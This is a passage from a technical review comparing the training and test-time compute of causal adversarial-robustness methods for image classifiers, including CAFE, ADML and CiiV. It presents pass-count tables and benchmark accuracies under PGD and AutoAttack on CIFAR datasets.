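By this standard, CAFE's gains of about one point on the stronger defences are small but not negligible. Lee and colleagues used ADML to raise the score of a WideResNet-28-10 trained with synthetic images by 6.5 points to 70.5%, almost the score of the 2023 WideResNet-70-16. If another group could reproduce this, it would be remarkable, because ten epochs of ADML would raise the score about as much as a sevenfold increase in network size together with a larger and better set of images. The natural next experiment is to apply ADML to the leading network.

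Within each paper, the causal terms also compare well with using a larger network. CAFE on ResNet-18 (46.2%) outscored plain adversarial training on the much larger WideResNet-34-10 (45.6%), but with TRADES, MART, AWP or HELP, the larger network without CAFE was ahead by about two points. ADML on ResNet-18 outscored WideResNet-70-10 without ADML for all four defences tested.

### Training cost

Most of the causal papers give no running times, but we can estimate the computation from their training procedures by counting passes, where one pass takes one image forward and backward through the network. Ordinary training needs one pass per image in each epoch. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs ten passes to build the perturbation and one to update the network, for a total of 11. With a single attack step, it needs two.

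| Method | Passes per image and epoch | Epochs | Total per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| CiiV, two masks | 2 | 110 | 220 |
| CiiV, nine masks | 9 | 110 | 990 |
| PGD adversarial training, CiiV paper | 11 | 110 | 1,210 |
| PGD adversarial training, CAFE and ADML papers | 11 | 120 | 1,320 |
| ADML | about 11 | 130 | about 1,430 |
| CAFE | 11, then at least 12 | 120 + 120 | at least 2,760 |

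These are counts of passes, not measured times. A graphics card with enough memory can process nine masked copies of an image at once, whereas PGD steps have to run one after another. CiiV may therefore save more time than the counts suggest when the card would otherwise be partly idle.

CausalIB takes little more compute than ordinary training, because extra noise draws repeat only the final calculation. It is less accurate under PGD than adversarial training, but that is easier to accept because it uses about a tenth of the compute.

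ADML adds ten epochs to 120, an increase of about 8%. Each added epoch takes roughly as much computation as an epoch of adversarial training, because most of the computation goes into building the perturbations and ADML builds them for every image. The two losses then need about as many passes as an ordinary update, since misclassified images in the second half of the batch need two passes and the other images in that half need none.

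CAFE requires the most computation of these methods. It needs one adversarially trained network to produce the inverted images, then a second network trained from scratch using those images. The estimate of 12 passes assumes that Kim and colleagues compute each inverted image once and store it. If they recomputed it in every epoch with ten steps, the estimate would be 22 passes and the total about 3,960. Neither total includes training the two smaller networks, which also requires attacked images.

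CAFE therefore takes at least twice as much computation as the baseline in the results table. A fairer control would be a second network trained to match the first network's predictions, without the causal step. It would use a similar amount of computation and would also benefit from an already trained predecessor. Doubling the baseline's epochs would be a poor control, because longer adversarial training tends to overfit.

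Adding adversarial training made CiiV more robust to l∞ attacks, but the combination could require by far the most computation. If every PGD step averages over nine masks, each image needs 99 passes per epoch. If the attack uses only one mask per step and the final update uses nine, each image needs 19. With that much computation, one could train a considerably larger network with ordinary adversarial training.

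HICAT's small measured overhead is relative to UIAT, whose additional helpful perturbations already make it more expensive than plain adversarial training.

### CiiV with fewer masks

CiiV needs little compute for training, though the amount depends on the number of masks. Tang and colleagues also tested fewer masks on CIFAR-100. The pass counts are based on the assumption that the default setting sends all nine masked copies through the network.

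| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Passes | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM adversarial training | 2 | 51.99% | 22.54% | 18.31% |
| CiiV, two masks | 2 | 56.45% | 21.57% | 21.03% |
| CiiV, five masks | 5 | 58.34% | 22.34% | 22.61% |
| CiiV, nine masks | 9 | 58.88% | 23.63% | 23.05% |
| PGD adversarial training | 11 | 56.48% | 22.56% | 20.04% |

The two-mask version is the best argument for CiiV in terms of computation. It matches PGD adversarial training on clean images and scores a point higher under AutoAttack, with less than a fifth of the passes. Using nine masks instead of two takes 4.5 times as much computation and adds two points, but five masks already provide most of that gain.

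Two things weaken this argument. Using fewer masks makes each gradient noisier, so if the network also used only two masks at test time, AutoAttack may have overstated its robustness more than the nine-mask version's. PGD adversarial training was a point ahead under the simpler PGD attack. The FGSM adversarial training baseline may also be weak. On CIFAR-10, it scored 37.94% under AutoAttack in the CiiV paper, but the one-step method from *Fast is better than free* (2020) reaches 43.21% on RobustBench with a network of about the same size. That matches CiiV's nine-mask score with about two passes per image, although CiiV is 3.6 points more accurate on clean images.

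### Test-time cost

Adversarial training, CAFE, ADML and HICAT all produce networks that classify an image in one forward pass, so any extra computation is confined to training. CiiV needs one forward pass for each mask it averages over, so a prediction with nine masks takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The extra forward passes at prediction time can use up the saving in training fairly quickly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and nine-mask CiiV saves 220 forward-and-backward passes on each compared with PGD adversarial training, or 11 million in total. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the saving equals about 33 million forward passes. Each prediction needs eight extra forward passes, which use up the saving after roughly 4 million predictions. With two masks, the saving would last for about 150 million predictions.

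Randomized smoothing also needs one forward pass for every noisy copy. CausalDiff is much slower, taking about 450 times as long per image as an ordinary large network. Its accuracy of 83.01% under AutoAttack is well above the 73.71% of the leading network on RobustBench, but that network needs only one forward pass, and its score comes from the full test set, while CausalDiff was tested on 512 images.
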